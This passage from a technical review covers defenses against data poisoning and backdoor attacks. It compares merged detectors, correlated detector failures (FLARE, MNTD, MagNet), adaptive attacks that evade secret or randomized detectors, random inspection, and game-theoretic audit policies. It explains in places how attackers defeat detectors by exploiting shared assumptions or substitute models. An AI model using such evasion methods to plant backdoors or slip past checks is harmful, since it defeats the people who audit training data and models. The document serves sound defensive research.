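| At least two of three | 112 | 6 | 112 |
| Any of three | 124 | 287 | 57 |

The any-detector rule misses only one poisoned example, but it flags 411 examples in total, more than twice the 188 that people can inspect. Sorting the flagged examples by their best rank from any detector would be better than a random order, but if the three lists have different examples at the top, the inspection budget reaches only about 62 places down each list. An attacker could also waste up to a third of the budget by filling the top of one list with odd but harmless examples. Under the median rule, the same decoys would have to fool two detectors.

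### Measuring whether detectors miss the same examples

These figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent. If all three detectors missed the same 25 poisoned examples, neither rule would find any of them, and merging would be no better than using a single detector. Merging therefore helps only if one attack cannot defeat most of the signals at once, which adding more detectors does not guarantee. The best-rank rule has a weaker requirement, since it needs only one signal to survive the attack.

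A defender can test this by planting known poisoned examples and recording which ones each detector misses within the budget. For two detectors A and B, a simple measure is

overlap = P(both miss) / ( P(A misses) · P(B misses) )

The overlap between two detectors is the number of poisoned examples they both miss divided by the number expected if their misses were independent, so it is 1 when the misses are independent. If each detector misses 20 of 100 poisoned examples, we would expect both to miss about 4 under independence. If they actually both miss 16, the overlap is 16/4 = 4, close to the maximum of 5 at this miss rate. The detectors should flag the same share of clean examples in this test, since a detector can reduce its misses by flagging more examples.

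Low overlap on fixed attacks may not last once an attacker designs examples to evade a detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measured this for images altered to make an already trained classifier err. The researchers designed altered images to evade each of three separately published detectors and counted how often those images also evaded the other two. Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognize altered images, one from the pixels and one from the classifier's inner layers. The third estimated how unusual an image's final-layer representation was.

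| Images designed to evade | Also evaded the pixel detector | Also evaded the inner-layer detector | Also evaded the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | – |

An attacker who beats either trained detector has nearly always beaten the final-layer detector too, so combining the two adds little protection over the trained detector alone. An attacker who has beaten only the final-layer detector still has most of the work of beating a trained detector left to do.

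Detectors that overlap heavily should share one vote. *RRF102* (2020), which merged more than a hundred search rankings, describes first merging each system's rankings into one and then merging the results, so that the system with the most entries cannot dominate. A defender with seven spectral rankings and two others could do the same by type of signal. Otherwise, an attacker who evades the spectral methods would control seven of the nine votes, and therefore the median.

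### Five detectors that failed together

Detectors can look different and still rest on the same assumption. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares five published detectors on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned. Two of them, activation clustering and confusion training, were described earlier. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction survives when the pixel values are amplified, MSPC does the same for selected pixels, and IBD-PSC scales the network's weights instead. Hou and colleagues argue that all five assume a network learns the trigger more easily than the ordinary content of the images.

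Researchers usually test such detectors on attacks in which the trigger always leads to one target class. Hou and colleagues added attacks in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one, and others in which the poisoned images have random wrong labels. For the shifted labels, the network has to recognize the object as well as the trigger, so the trigger is no longer a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector flagged in some of these attacks.

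| Attack | Poisoned labels | Activation clustering | SCALE-UP | MSPC | IBD-PSC | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | One target | 99.5 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended picture | One target | 0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean-label | One target | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Image warping | One target | 90.4 | 26.3 | 55.1 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
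| Fixed patch | Next class | 0 | 20.4 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 100 |
| Fixed patch | Random | 0.7 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Image warping | Random | 0.3 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 80.5 |

Hou and colleagues did not combine the five detectors, but their figures put bounds on how well a combination could have done. In each of the eight one-target attacks they tested, at least three detectors found more than 90% of the poisoned images. Their figures imply that a majority vote would have found at least 88% in every attack, even though activation clustering found none in two of the attacks and confusion training found none in one. A vote would therefore have improved on choosing a single detector without knowing whether it suited the attack.

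In the other 14 attacks, no detector found more than 35% of the poisoned images. A majority vote could not have found more than 29%, because it catches an image only if at least three of the five detectors flag it. The detectors probably found many of these images by chance. For example, with the patch and shifted labels, SCALE-UP flagged 20.4% of the poisoned images and 19.9% of the clean ones. Having people inspect every image flagged by any detector would not have been practical, since SCALE-UP alone flagged at least 6,800 clean images in every one-target attack.

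A few entries in the full results are identical for different detectors or attacks, which suggests copying errors, but the pattern holds without them. None of these attackers had studied the detectors either. Changing how the poisoned images were labeled was enough to defeat all five detectors at once, just as the attacks on latent separability defeated four representation-based detectors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also reports that one attack, which mixes correctly and incorrectly labeled poison, significantly weakened a wide range of defenses.

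Detectors can also share data. Han and colleagues cite tests by Zeng and colleagues on five defenses that compare suspect examples with a supposedly clean reference set. All five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. If a defender ran all five with the same contaminated set, they would fail together even if their methods differed.

### FLARE combines evidence from every layer

Hou and colleagues' own method, FLARE, combines evidence from different layers before making any decision, because they had found that no single layer separated poisoned from clean images in every attack. With shifted labels, for example, the patch was visible in shallow and middle layers but faded in deeper ones.

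The defender trains a network on the suspect data and passes every training image through it. FLARE uses the average and variance the network recorded for each layer to measure how unusual each activation is, and keeps only the most unusual value from each channel. It then joins these values across layers into one long vector per image and compresses that vector to a few dimensions.

A clustering algorithm then divides the whole training set into two groups. FLARE treats as poisoned the group with the greater stability, defined as

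stability = λ_end − λ_start

where λ_start is the density at which the group first appears and λ_end the density at which it breaks into smaller groups. Poisoned images share a trigger and should form one tight group, while clean images break up by class. To keep the classes from forming stable groups of their own, FLARE drops the last few layers one at a time until the clean images hold together.

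FLARE found 80.5 to 100% of the poisoned images across the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 0.27% of the clean ones. However, it collects one kind of evidence in many places rather than combining different kinds of detectors, and it still assumes that poisoned images cluster tightly somewhere in the network.

The adaptive test was weaker than its results suggest. Hou and colleagues used the patch attack that Qi and colleagues had designed to hide from representation-based detectors. FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned images with 1.05% false positives, so about nine in ten flagged images were poisoned, which is excellent for an inspector. But the attack was not designed to evade a detector that combines layers. The test also used 5,000 poisoned images, while Qi and colleagues had needed only 150 and had found that concealment was already less effective at 1,000. Hou and colleagues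 also tested smaller attacks, but none with fewer than 1,000 poisoned images. It is still unknown how well FLARE would do against 150 concealed images or against an attacker who targets every layer.

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) suggests training several simple networks with different numbers of filters and layers, checking each for the same signal, and treating a class as poisoned only if, for example, more than half of them reveal a trigger in that class. This protects against one badly chosen network. Like averaging influence scores over several training runs or pooling autoencoders, it does not help if the attack hides the signal from every model.

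### Attacks aimed at the whole combination

The most direct tests of a combination come from research on altered inputs, where the attacker can optimize against every component at once. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, averaged three attribution methods: a plain gradient map, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They scaled each map so that its scores added up to one, then took the mean. Their theoretical argument is that

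average error of the methods = error of the averaged map + average disagreement between each method and the averaged map

where the errors are squared distances from a hypothetical true explanation. The averaged map is therefore better than the typical method whenever the methods disagree. This doesn't make it better than the best one, and an attacker who pushes all three maps the same way raises the error without raising the disagreement.

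In the experiments, the attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their proportions in the average. The attacker altered each of 100 ImageNet pictures so that its explanation resembled another picture's. The attack increased the overlap between the two pictures' top 10% of pixels by 0.24 for the averaged map and by 0.40 to 0.49 for four individual methods. In a second test, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the picture. The averaged map kept 14% of the original relevance there, compared with 1 to 6% for the individual methods.

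Averaging roughly halved the damage in one test and left most of it in the other, and even this may overstate the protection. The attack on the average changed the pictures half as much as the mildest attack on a single method, and about an eighth as much as the strongest. Rieger and Hansen take this as further support for averaging, but it could equally mean that the attack stopped before using all the distortion available to it. A fair comparison would allow every attack the same amount of change.

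The attacker also could not alter the network. Rieger and Hansen cite work by Heo and colleagues in which an attacker who could change the weights misled all the explanation methods considered. When the trainer of a delivered model is under suspicion, all the methods depend on weights the trainer could have manipulated, and averaging cannot remove that shared weakness.

The results from He and colleagues are less encouraging. They attacked three combined defenses with full knowledge of each. The first defense compares a network's predictions on the original image, a version with fewer color levels and a smoothed version. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers unaware of the defense. The informed attack succeeded on every image. On the digits, it needed 23% more distortion (the Euclidean length of the change to the image) than an attack on color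 reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 it needed less.

The second defense checks the agreement between one general classifier and many specialists that each handle a subset of the classes. It raised the required distortion by 81%, but the attack again succeeded on every image. The third defense combines the pixel, inner-layer and final-layer detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it, the same principle as the best-rank rule. Fooling the unprotected network required a distortion of 0.11, and evading all three detectors as well required 0.18. He and colleagues describe both distortions as imperceptible and conclude that combining weak defenses does not make a strong one.

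### Raising the attacker's cost

Poisoning is harder than these attacks in one respect. A poisoner has to predict how a network that hasn't been trained yet will represent the training data, whereas He et al. could compute exactly how each pixel affected each detector. The 60% increase in distortion therefore doesn't estimate how much harder three different poison detectors would make an attack. Neither Hou et al.'s test nor the two studies of altered inputs measured this.

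*ATHENA* (2020) supports combining weak defenses but argues for using many of them. It trains classifiers on differently transformed copies of the data and finds that two or three transformations are rarely enough to cover every kind of attack, while a larger and more varied set can cover the rest. An attacker who knows the whole set must satisfy one more condition for each addition, but this helps the defender only if satisfying that condition makes another harder to meet or the backdoor less effective.

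Some attacks do show such a conflict. According to Abad and colleagues, the blended attack adapted to spectral defenses is well hidden in the representation but not in the picture, and the reverse is true of the image-warping attack. A defender who ranks examples by both signals and uses each example's best rank has a good chance of catching either attack. But Abad and colleagues describe another attack, Grond, as hidden in the picture, the representation and the weights, so one attack can in principle combine all three kinds of concealment. Grond's attacker trains the model, though, and it is less clear that someone who only supplies data could achieve all three.

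Abad and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of the defenses they surveyed combine methods from different stages of training, and fewer than 1% cover every stage. Merging rankings from different detectors makes sense against attackers who have not planned for them, because nobody knows in advance which detector will suit the attack. Against an adaptive attacker, the defender would need to know how often the attack still succeeds once the poisoned examples rank below the merged list's cutoff. If the backdoor still works almost every time, the extra detectors have made the attacker work harder but have not protected the inspection.

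## Does it help to keep the detector secret or the inspection random?

An attacker who knows every detector in a combination can prepare for all of them. A defender may therefore keep the detector's parameters secret, so that the attacker knows the method but not the exact test, or conceal which data it used to fit the detector. People can also inspect items drawn at random instead of those at the top of a list. Secrecy makes an item's score harder to predict, while random inspection works even against an attacker who has predicted every score correctly.

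### Keyed hypothesis tests

An attacker who knows a statistical test can often build data that pass it. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values of two sets together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. The paper compares a million values from a normal distribution centered on zero with a million planted values, each either −15 or 15. Half of the planted values ranked near the bottom and half near the top, so the two sets' average ranks matched. The test found no sign of a difference (p = 0.99).

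Their remedy is to transform the data with a secret function before testing. The defender draws the coefficients of a polynomial at random,

R(x) = c₄x⁴ + c₃x³ + c₂x² + c₁x + c₀

applies R to every value in a trusted set and in the new set, and runs the Mann–Whitney test on the results. The defender repeats this with several polynomials and combines the p-values by Stouffer's method, which converts each one to a z-score, adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number. The coefficients are the key, and the defender draws new ones for each test.

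Suppose the trusted values follow a standard normal distribution, and the planted values are all −3 or 3. Squaring turns every planted value into 9, which exceeds 99.7% of the squared trusted values, so the test detects the difference easily. Cubing leaves half of the planted values at each extreme, and the test misses them. An attacker who doesn't know the polynomial can't predict what the planted values will become.

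Cheng and colleagues tested planted values at four distances from zero, with 50 values in each set, nine polynomials and 1,000 repetitions. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for the planted sets, while sets without planted values seemed largely unaffected.

The key in these experiments was very small, allowing only 39 different tests. Each coefficient was −1, 0 or 1, the researchers excluded polynomials of degree below 2, and adding a constant or reversing all the signs does not change the result of a two-sided test. An attacker could check a planned batch against all 39 tests. The researchers chose this coefficient range for simplicity, and a defender could use a much larger one. They also used the same nine polynomials throughout, so the results don't show how much the protection varies from key to key.

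The planted sets contained no honest values, which made them far easier to detect than a typical poisoned batch. If 2.5% of a batch is poisoned, the chance that a new value ranks above a trusted one rises from 50% to only 51.25%, even if every poisoned value ranks above every clean one. Detecting that shift at three standard errors would take about 9,600 values in each set. The test also gives one result for the whole batch, so inspectors could use it to choose which batches to examine but not which items within them.

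### A key that determines how a detector learns

A key can influence much more than one transformation. *Defacement Detection with Passive Adversaries* (Bergadano, Carretto and colleagues, 2019) describes a keyed detector for defacement, the unauthorized alteration of a website. The system learns from earlier pages what content to accept. It then downloads the site's pages, scores how far they depart from that content, and alerts security staff when the score passes a threshold. An intruder who could repeat the learning would know which alterations stay below the threshold.

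The learning procedure is public, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but it takes a secret key as an extra input. The key determines

- which features of a page the detector uses
- which of the available example pages it learns from
- when it learns and when it tests
- the settings of the learning algorithm.

A secret key can determine which features and examples the detector learns from. These choices can require more bits than the key contains, but standard cryptographic functions can stretch a short key into a long, unpredictable string, with one bit to switch each feature or example on or off. The defender can change the key for every learning session. Without the key, an intruder can train a similar detector but not the same one, and so cannot be sure that an alteration that gets past the copy will also get past the original.

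Bergadano and colleagues monitored a large manufacturer's new website for a year. They report that the number of alerts was reasonable, that the alerts corresponded to anomalous content, and that nobody could have predicted them without the key. They assume a passive adversary, who watches the alarms but cannot alter the examples the detector learns from. That is a fair assumption for a website, where planting an example would mean defacing the site, but it does not hold for an adversary who supplies training data.

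A secret choice of examples does little by itself against such a supplier. If the defender fits a detector to a secret half of the earlier class of 5,000, which has 125 poisoned examples, that half will contain about 62 of them, give or take 6, and the poisoned share will still be close to 2.5%. A small reference set is more likely to be clean, but a random set of 100 examples from this class would contain no poison only about 8% of the time. A single poisoned reference image was enough to disable one of the detectors that Zeng and colleagues tested. Secrecy helps more when the private data come from a source the attacker never touched.

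A long key can also give false confidence. In encryption, a key with one wrong bit reveals nothing about the message. But two detectors whose keys differ by one bit may use nearly the same features and examples, so an item that evades one will probably evade the other. The attacker needs only an item that passes under most keys, not the key itself.

### A detector with random weights

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a randomized detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. The method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), scores whole models by how likely they are to contain a backdoor. An auditor with many delivered models could use the scores to decide which to examine first.

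1. The defender trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones on a small clean dataset, with randomly chosen triggers, target labels and poisoning rates.
2. The defender feeds ten query inputs to each model and joins the outputs into one long vector.
3. A small network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the backdoored models' vectors from the clean ones. The training adjusts the ten queries at the same time, so that they bring out the difference as clearly as possible.
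4. The defender feeds the finished queries to the delivered model and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

An attacker who knew the original version's meta-classifier weights and queries could train a backdoored model that always evaded detection, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

In the robust version, the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights and leaves them fixed, training only the queries until the network scores backdoored models higher than clean ones. Training the 4,096 models takes about 14 hours but is done only once, and training the original meta-classifier took about two minutes. A defender can therefore use new random weights for each inspection, which meets the requirement that a key be easy to replace.

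Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all of this except the random weights and the resulting queries. The attacker draws its own weights, tunes its own queries, and trains a backdoored model to evade this substitute detector. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, as a percentage. Guessing gives 50%.

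| Task and trigger | Original, ordinary attack | Robust, ordinary attack | Robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, inserted | 99.8 | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Digits, blended | 100.0 | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, inserted | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.5 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Speech, inserted | 99.9 | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Speech, blended | 99.8 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Electricity use, inserted | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 |
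| Electricity use, blended | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews, inserted | 89.2 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

On average, the robust version scored 96% against ordinary attacks and 89% against the adaptive one. The paper says adaptive attacks sometimes made models easier to detect, but this is true only compared with the original detector. The adaptive attack lowered the robust detector's AUC in all nine cases.

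Random weights clearly helped, since the same kind of attacker had defeated the original completely. But this attacker prepared for only one substitute. A model trained to evade many random meta-classifiers at once might also evade the defender's, and Xu and colleagues did not test that.

### Attacks that do not need the key

Suppose the attacker knows how the defender draws the key but not the result. For a planned item x, let c(x) be the share of keys under which the detector would flag it. The attacker will choose the item with the lowest c(x), so the secret protects the defender only as much as

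min c(x), over all items x that still serve the attacker's purpose

If a defender secretly picks one of ten detectors at random, each with a different weakness, and every item useful to the attacker triggers at least six of them, the chosen detector will catch the attacker at least 60% of the time. But if one useful item evades all ten, secrecy doesn't help, and it wouldn't help with a million detectors that shared that weakness.

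*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines a defense close to the second case. MagNet protects an image classifier with autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct ordinary images. It rejects an image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Otherwise, it picks an autoencoder at random and classifies that autoencoder's reconstruction. MagNet's designers claimed protection only against an attacker who knows the classifier and the method but not the autoencoders' parameters.

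Carlini and Wagner kept to that restriction. They trained their own autoencoders and designed altered images to defeat them. The images also defeated the defender's separately trained autoencoders 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, though the alterations had to be 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than for an unprotected classifier. Networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to have the same weaknesses, but MagNet depended on the assumption that networks with different parameters have different ones.

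This attack succeeded far more completely than the one on robust MNTD. One possible reason is that Carlini and Wagner prepared for 32 substitutes instead of one. Another is that MagNet's autoencoders were all trained on similar data for the same goal, whereas MNTD's meta-classifier keeps its random weights. The attack on MagNet also altered single images, while the attacker against MNTD trained a whole model, so comparing the two results can't show how much random weights help.

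Drawing new randomness for every input does not prevent this kind of preparation either. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe a defense that randomly transformed each image and resisted the best attacks of its time. Later researchers overcame it by including the same transformations in the attack. The altered image then worked for most of the transformations, so the attacker no longer needed to guess the next one.

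Some evidence does favor randomization. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomized both the training and the use of a detector and reports better robustness on intrusion and spam data than random forests, which already contain some randomness. It is less clear how well this defense would work against an attacker who plans for the detector's average behavior.

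### Repeated attempts

Fresh randomness has another disadvantage when an attacker can try again. If a defense handles a given attack correctly with probability p on each attempt, it handles all N independent attempts correctly with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, it withstands all 100 of 100 identical attempts only 37% of the time. A defense without randomness gives the same answer every time, so repeating the same attack doesn't help the attacker.

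Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They demonstrated it on CIFAR-10 by comparing the usual version of randomized smoothing, which draws new noise for every prediction, with one that reuses the same noise. The usual version was less robust against a persistent attacker at every number of noisy copies they tried, including the 100 that the designers of randomized smoothing used.

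They then tested whether the randomness had provided any protection by attacking fixed and random versions of three defenses with full knowledge of each. Randomized smoothing was equally robust in both versions once it used about five noisy copies, and a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model performed nearly identically in both. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and alternating among three worked as well as random noise.

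Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step. They may be right, but the loss of 21 percentage points from removing randomness is large and conflicts with their general claim that removing it does not reduce robustness. The randomness may provide real protection, or the attack may have worked poorly against changing noise.

Reusing a secret protects against plain repetition, but it gives the attacker time to study the secret. Cheng and colleagues warn that their keyed test assumes learning ends before testing begins. If the two alternate, an attacker can tell from the model's behavior whether it accepted a poisoned batch, and plan the next one accordingly. Fresh randomness does not fully prevent attackers from learning this way. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated a detector whose random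 answers misled a naive attacker. Once the attacker noticed and allowed for the inconsistent answers, its rate of successful evasion rose by 16.7%.

How much secrecy or random inspection helps depends on how difficult and risky each attempt is for the attacker. Querying an image classifier may take almost no effort and carry almost no risk. A data supplier might get one attempt a month, learn little from each, and lose the contract if the defender finds a single poisoned example.

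### What random checks can find

A fixed rule that inspects the top k items never reaches an item ranked below k, however often the defender repeats the inspection. An attacker who knows that a poisoned example ranks below k therefore knows that no inspector will see it. A random check gives every item some chance of being inspected, and the attacker cannot change that chance by changing the scores.

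Suppose a training set has N examples, P of them poisoned, and people inspect m examples drawn at random. The probability that they see no poisoned example is

C(N − P, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. With 50,000 examples, 150 poisoned ones and 500 checks, this is 22%, so the inspectors see at least one poisoned example 78% of the time. They see 1.5 on average.

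Inspectors can look at a poisoned example without recognizing it. If they recognize only 14% of the poisoned examples they see, roughly the rate for clean-label images in the annotator study, the chance of catching at least one falls from 78% to 19%. Perfect inspectors would need about 1,000 checks to reach a 95% chance, and these inspectors would need about 7,100. At the annotators' false-alarm rate, a sample of 500 would also produce about 46 false alarms, so any poisoned image the inspectors caught would be among nearly fifty flagged images that need a second look.

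Removing the one or two poisoned examples in such a sample would leave about 148 in the training data, enough to plant the backdoor. Random checks are useful because a defender who finds a poisoned example can then take further steps, such as rejecting the delivery or searching for similar examples. SAGE needed two known poisoned examples to start its search. A random sample of 500 would have a 44% chance of including at least two, but inspectors who recognize 14% of poisoned examples would have only about a 2% chance of identifying two.

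Random inspection also depends on the attacker needing many poisoned items. If an attack requires only 25 poisoned examples among the 50,000, a random sample of 500 has a 22% chance of including at least one. If a model has one incriminating feature among 131,000, a random sample of 500 features has a 0.4% chance of including it. Random inspection is therefore much better suited to training data than to learned features.

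A defender can split the inspection budget between the top of the ranking and a random draw from the other examples. Consider the class of 5,000 with 125 poisoned examples and a budget of 188 inspections. Suppose the ranking is either perfect or so manipulated that all the poisoned examples fall below place 188.

| Random checks | Poisoned seen, perfect ranking | Poisoned seen, manipulated ranking | Chance of seeing any, manipulated ranking |
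|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0 | 0% |
| 38 | 125 | 1.0 on average | 63% |
| 94 | 95 on average | 2.4 on average | 91% |
| 188 | 4.7 on average | 4.7 on average | 99% |

With a perfect ranking, the first 38 random checks would not cause the defender to miss any poisoned examples, because the ranking needs only 125 places. With a real ranking, the defender would miss some poisoned examples ranked between 151 and 188, but could tell if the ranking had failed. If random checks find poison about as often as checks at the top of the list, the scores are not working. Random checks also help when the person who computes the scores is dishonest, provided that someone else picks the random sample.

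Repetition can work for or against the defender. Suppose a supplier delivers five poisoned batches, and random checks expose each with probability 78%. An attacker who needs only one batch to get through succeeds 71% of the time. But if the first discovery ends the contract, the chance that all five get through is about 0.05%. That chance rises to about 35% if inspectors expose each batch with probability only 19%.

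### Mixed strategies

Drawing items uniformly at random ignores what the defender knows about where an attack would do the most harm. The defender can use that knowledge and remain unpredictable by playing what game theory calls a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The attacker may know the probabilities, but the defender makes the draw after the attacker has committed to an attack.

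Suppose a defender can inspect only one of two groups of training examples, those with high suspicion scores or those with low ones. The attacker puts its poison in one group. Undetected poison does 6 units of harm in the high-scoring group but only 3 in the low-scoring group, because hiding it there weakens the attack. For now, assume inspectors recognize any poison they see.

| Defender inspects | Harm if poison is in the high group | Harm if poison is in the low group |
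|---|---|---|
| High group | 0 | 3 |
| Low group | 6 | 0 |

If the defender always inspects the high group, the attacker uses the low group and does 3 units of harm. If the defender always inspects the low group, the harm is 6. Now let the defender inspect the high group with probability q. The attacker expects to do 6(1 − q) units of harm in the high group and 3q in the low group, and will choose whichever is larger. The defender does best by making the two equal:

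6(1 − q) = 3q, so q = 2/3

The expected harm is then 2 units wherever the attacker puts the poison, a third less than under the best fixed rule, even though the attacker knows the probabilities. A coin toss would be no better than the best fixed rule, because the attacker would choose the high group, for an expected harm of 3 units.

Researchers have developed this idea mainly for security alerts, which are also too numerous for the available people to check. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues) presented an early model, and *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to database audits. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts.

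In Yan and colleagues' model, the auditor randomizes the order in which inspectors go through the types of alert. A cap on each type keeps the first one from using up the whole budget. The attacker sees the policy and then picks a target or decides not to attack. If the auditor catches the attack with probability P, the attacker's expected gain is

(1 − P) × reward − P × penalty − cost of the attack

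Random inspection can therefore deter an attacker it would usually fail to catch. With a reward of 10, a penalty of 40 and a cost of 1, an attack is no longer worthwhile once P exceeds 18%. An insider with a job to lose might face such a penalty, but someone who anonymously poisons a web-scale dataset faces none, so P would have to exceed 90% to deter them.

Finding the best policy is hard in general. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of alert types, and Yan and colleagues prove that setting the caps is NP-hard even when the order is fixed. Their approximate method starts with a few orders, finds the best probabilities for them, and adds another order whenever it would improve the result. They report that, on hospital logs and a set of 1,000 credit applications, the method significantly outperformed policies that ignore the attacker's response.

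### Reported gains against an attacker who adapts

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker and a defender who both act repeatedly. The attacker knows the defender's policy, every open alert and all past inspections, but not the current random draw. Because the defender makes a new draw in each period, the attacker learns nothing more about the policy from earlier draws.

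Their method starts with a few policies for each side and calculates the best mixed strategies among them. It then trains one neural network to find the attacker's best response to the defender's mixture, and another to find the defender's best response to the attacker's. It adds both responses to the policies and repeats the process until neither side can gain much. This took fewer than 15 rounds in their experiments. *SAC-AP* (2022) uses a similar procedure with a different learning algorithm.

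In the first test, ordinary traffic on a simulated network set off about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and the defender could inspect 1,000 in the main comparison. Inspecting so few can still catch attacks, because one attack may set off many alerts and the model counts it as caught if people inspect any of them. A brute-force attack adds 1,230 alerts to a type that normally has about 7,200, so ten random checks of that type catch it about 79% of the time. A web attack adds only 6 alerts to a type that normally has about 1,600, so even 100 checks catch it only 32% of the time. The policy learns to take these differences into account when dividing the budget among alert types.

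In expected loss, the learned policy did 50% better than spreading the budget evenly over the alert types. The even spread did significantly better than the detection software's fixed priorities, which let attackers choose alerts that people rarely inspected. The 50% figure therefore compares careful weighting with even weighting, and does not measure the benefit of randomness over a fixed order. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the defender's results about 5% worse in the first test and less than 10% worse in the second.

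For their main results, Tong and colleagues trained the attacker with the same method as the defender, so a more capable attacker might do more damage. An older policy did 8 to 13% better than theirs against a simpler attacker that always chose the most harmful fraud within its budget. They point out that the older policy's performance could drop by nearly 18% against an attacker that planned more carefully.

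The model also assumes that anyone who inspects an attacker's alert will recognize the attack. In the game with two groups, randomizing helps only if inspectors recognize more than half of the poison they see. If they recognize a share r of it, the attacker can expect to do at least 6(1 − r) units of harm in the high group, even if the defender always inspects that group. When r is one half or less, this is at least as much harm as the attacker could do in the low group, so the defender should inspect the high group every time. At r = 0.14, this fixed policy is the best possible, and it still allows 5.16 units of harm out of 6.
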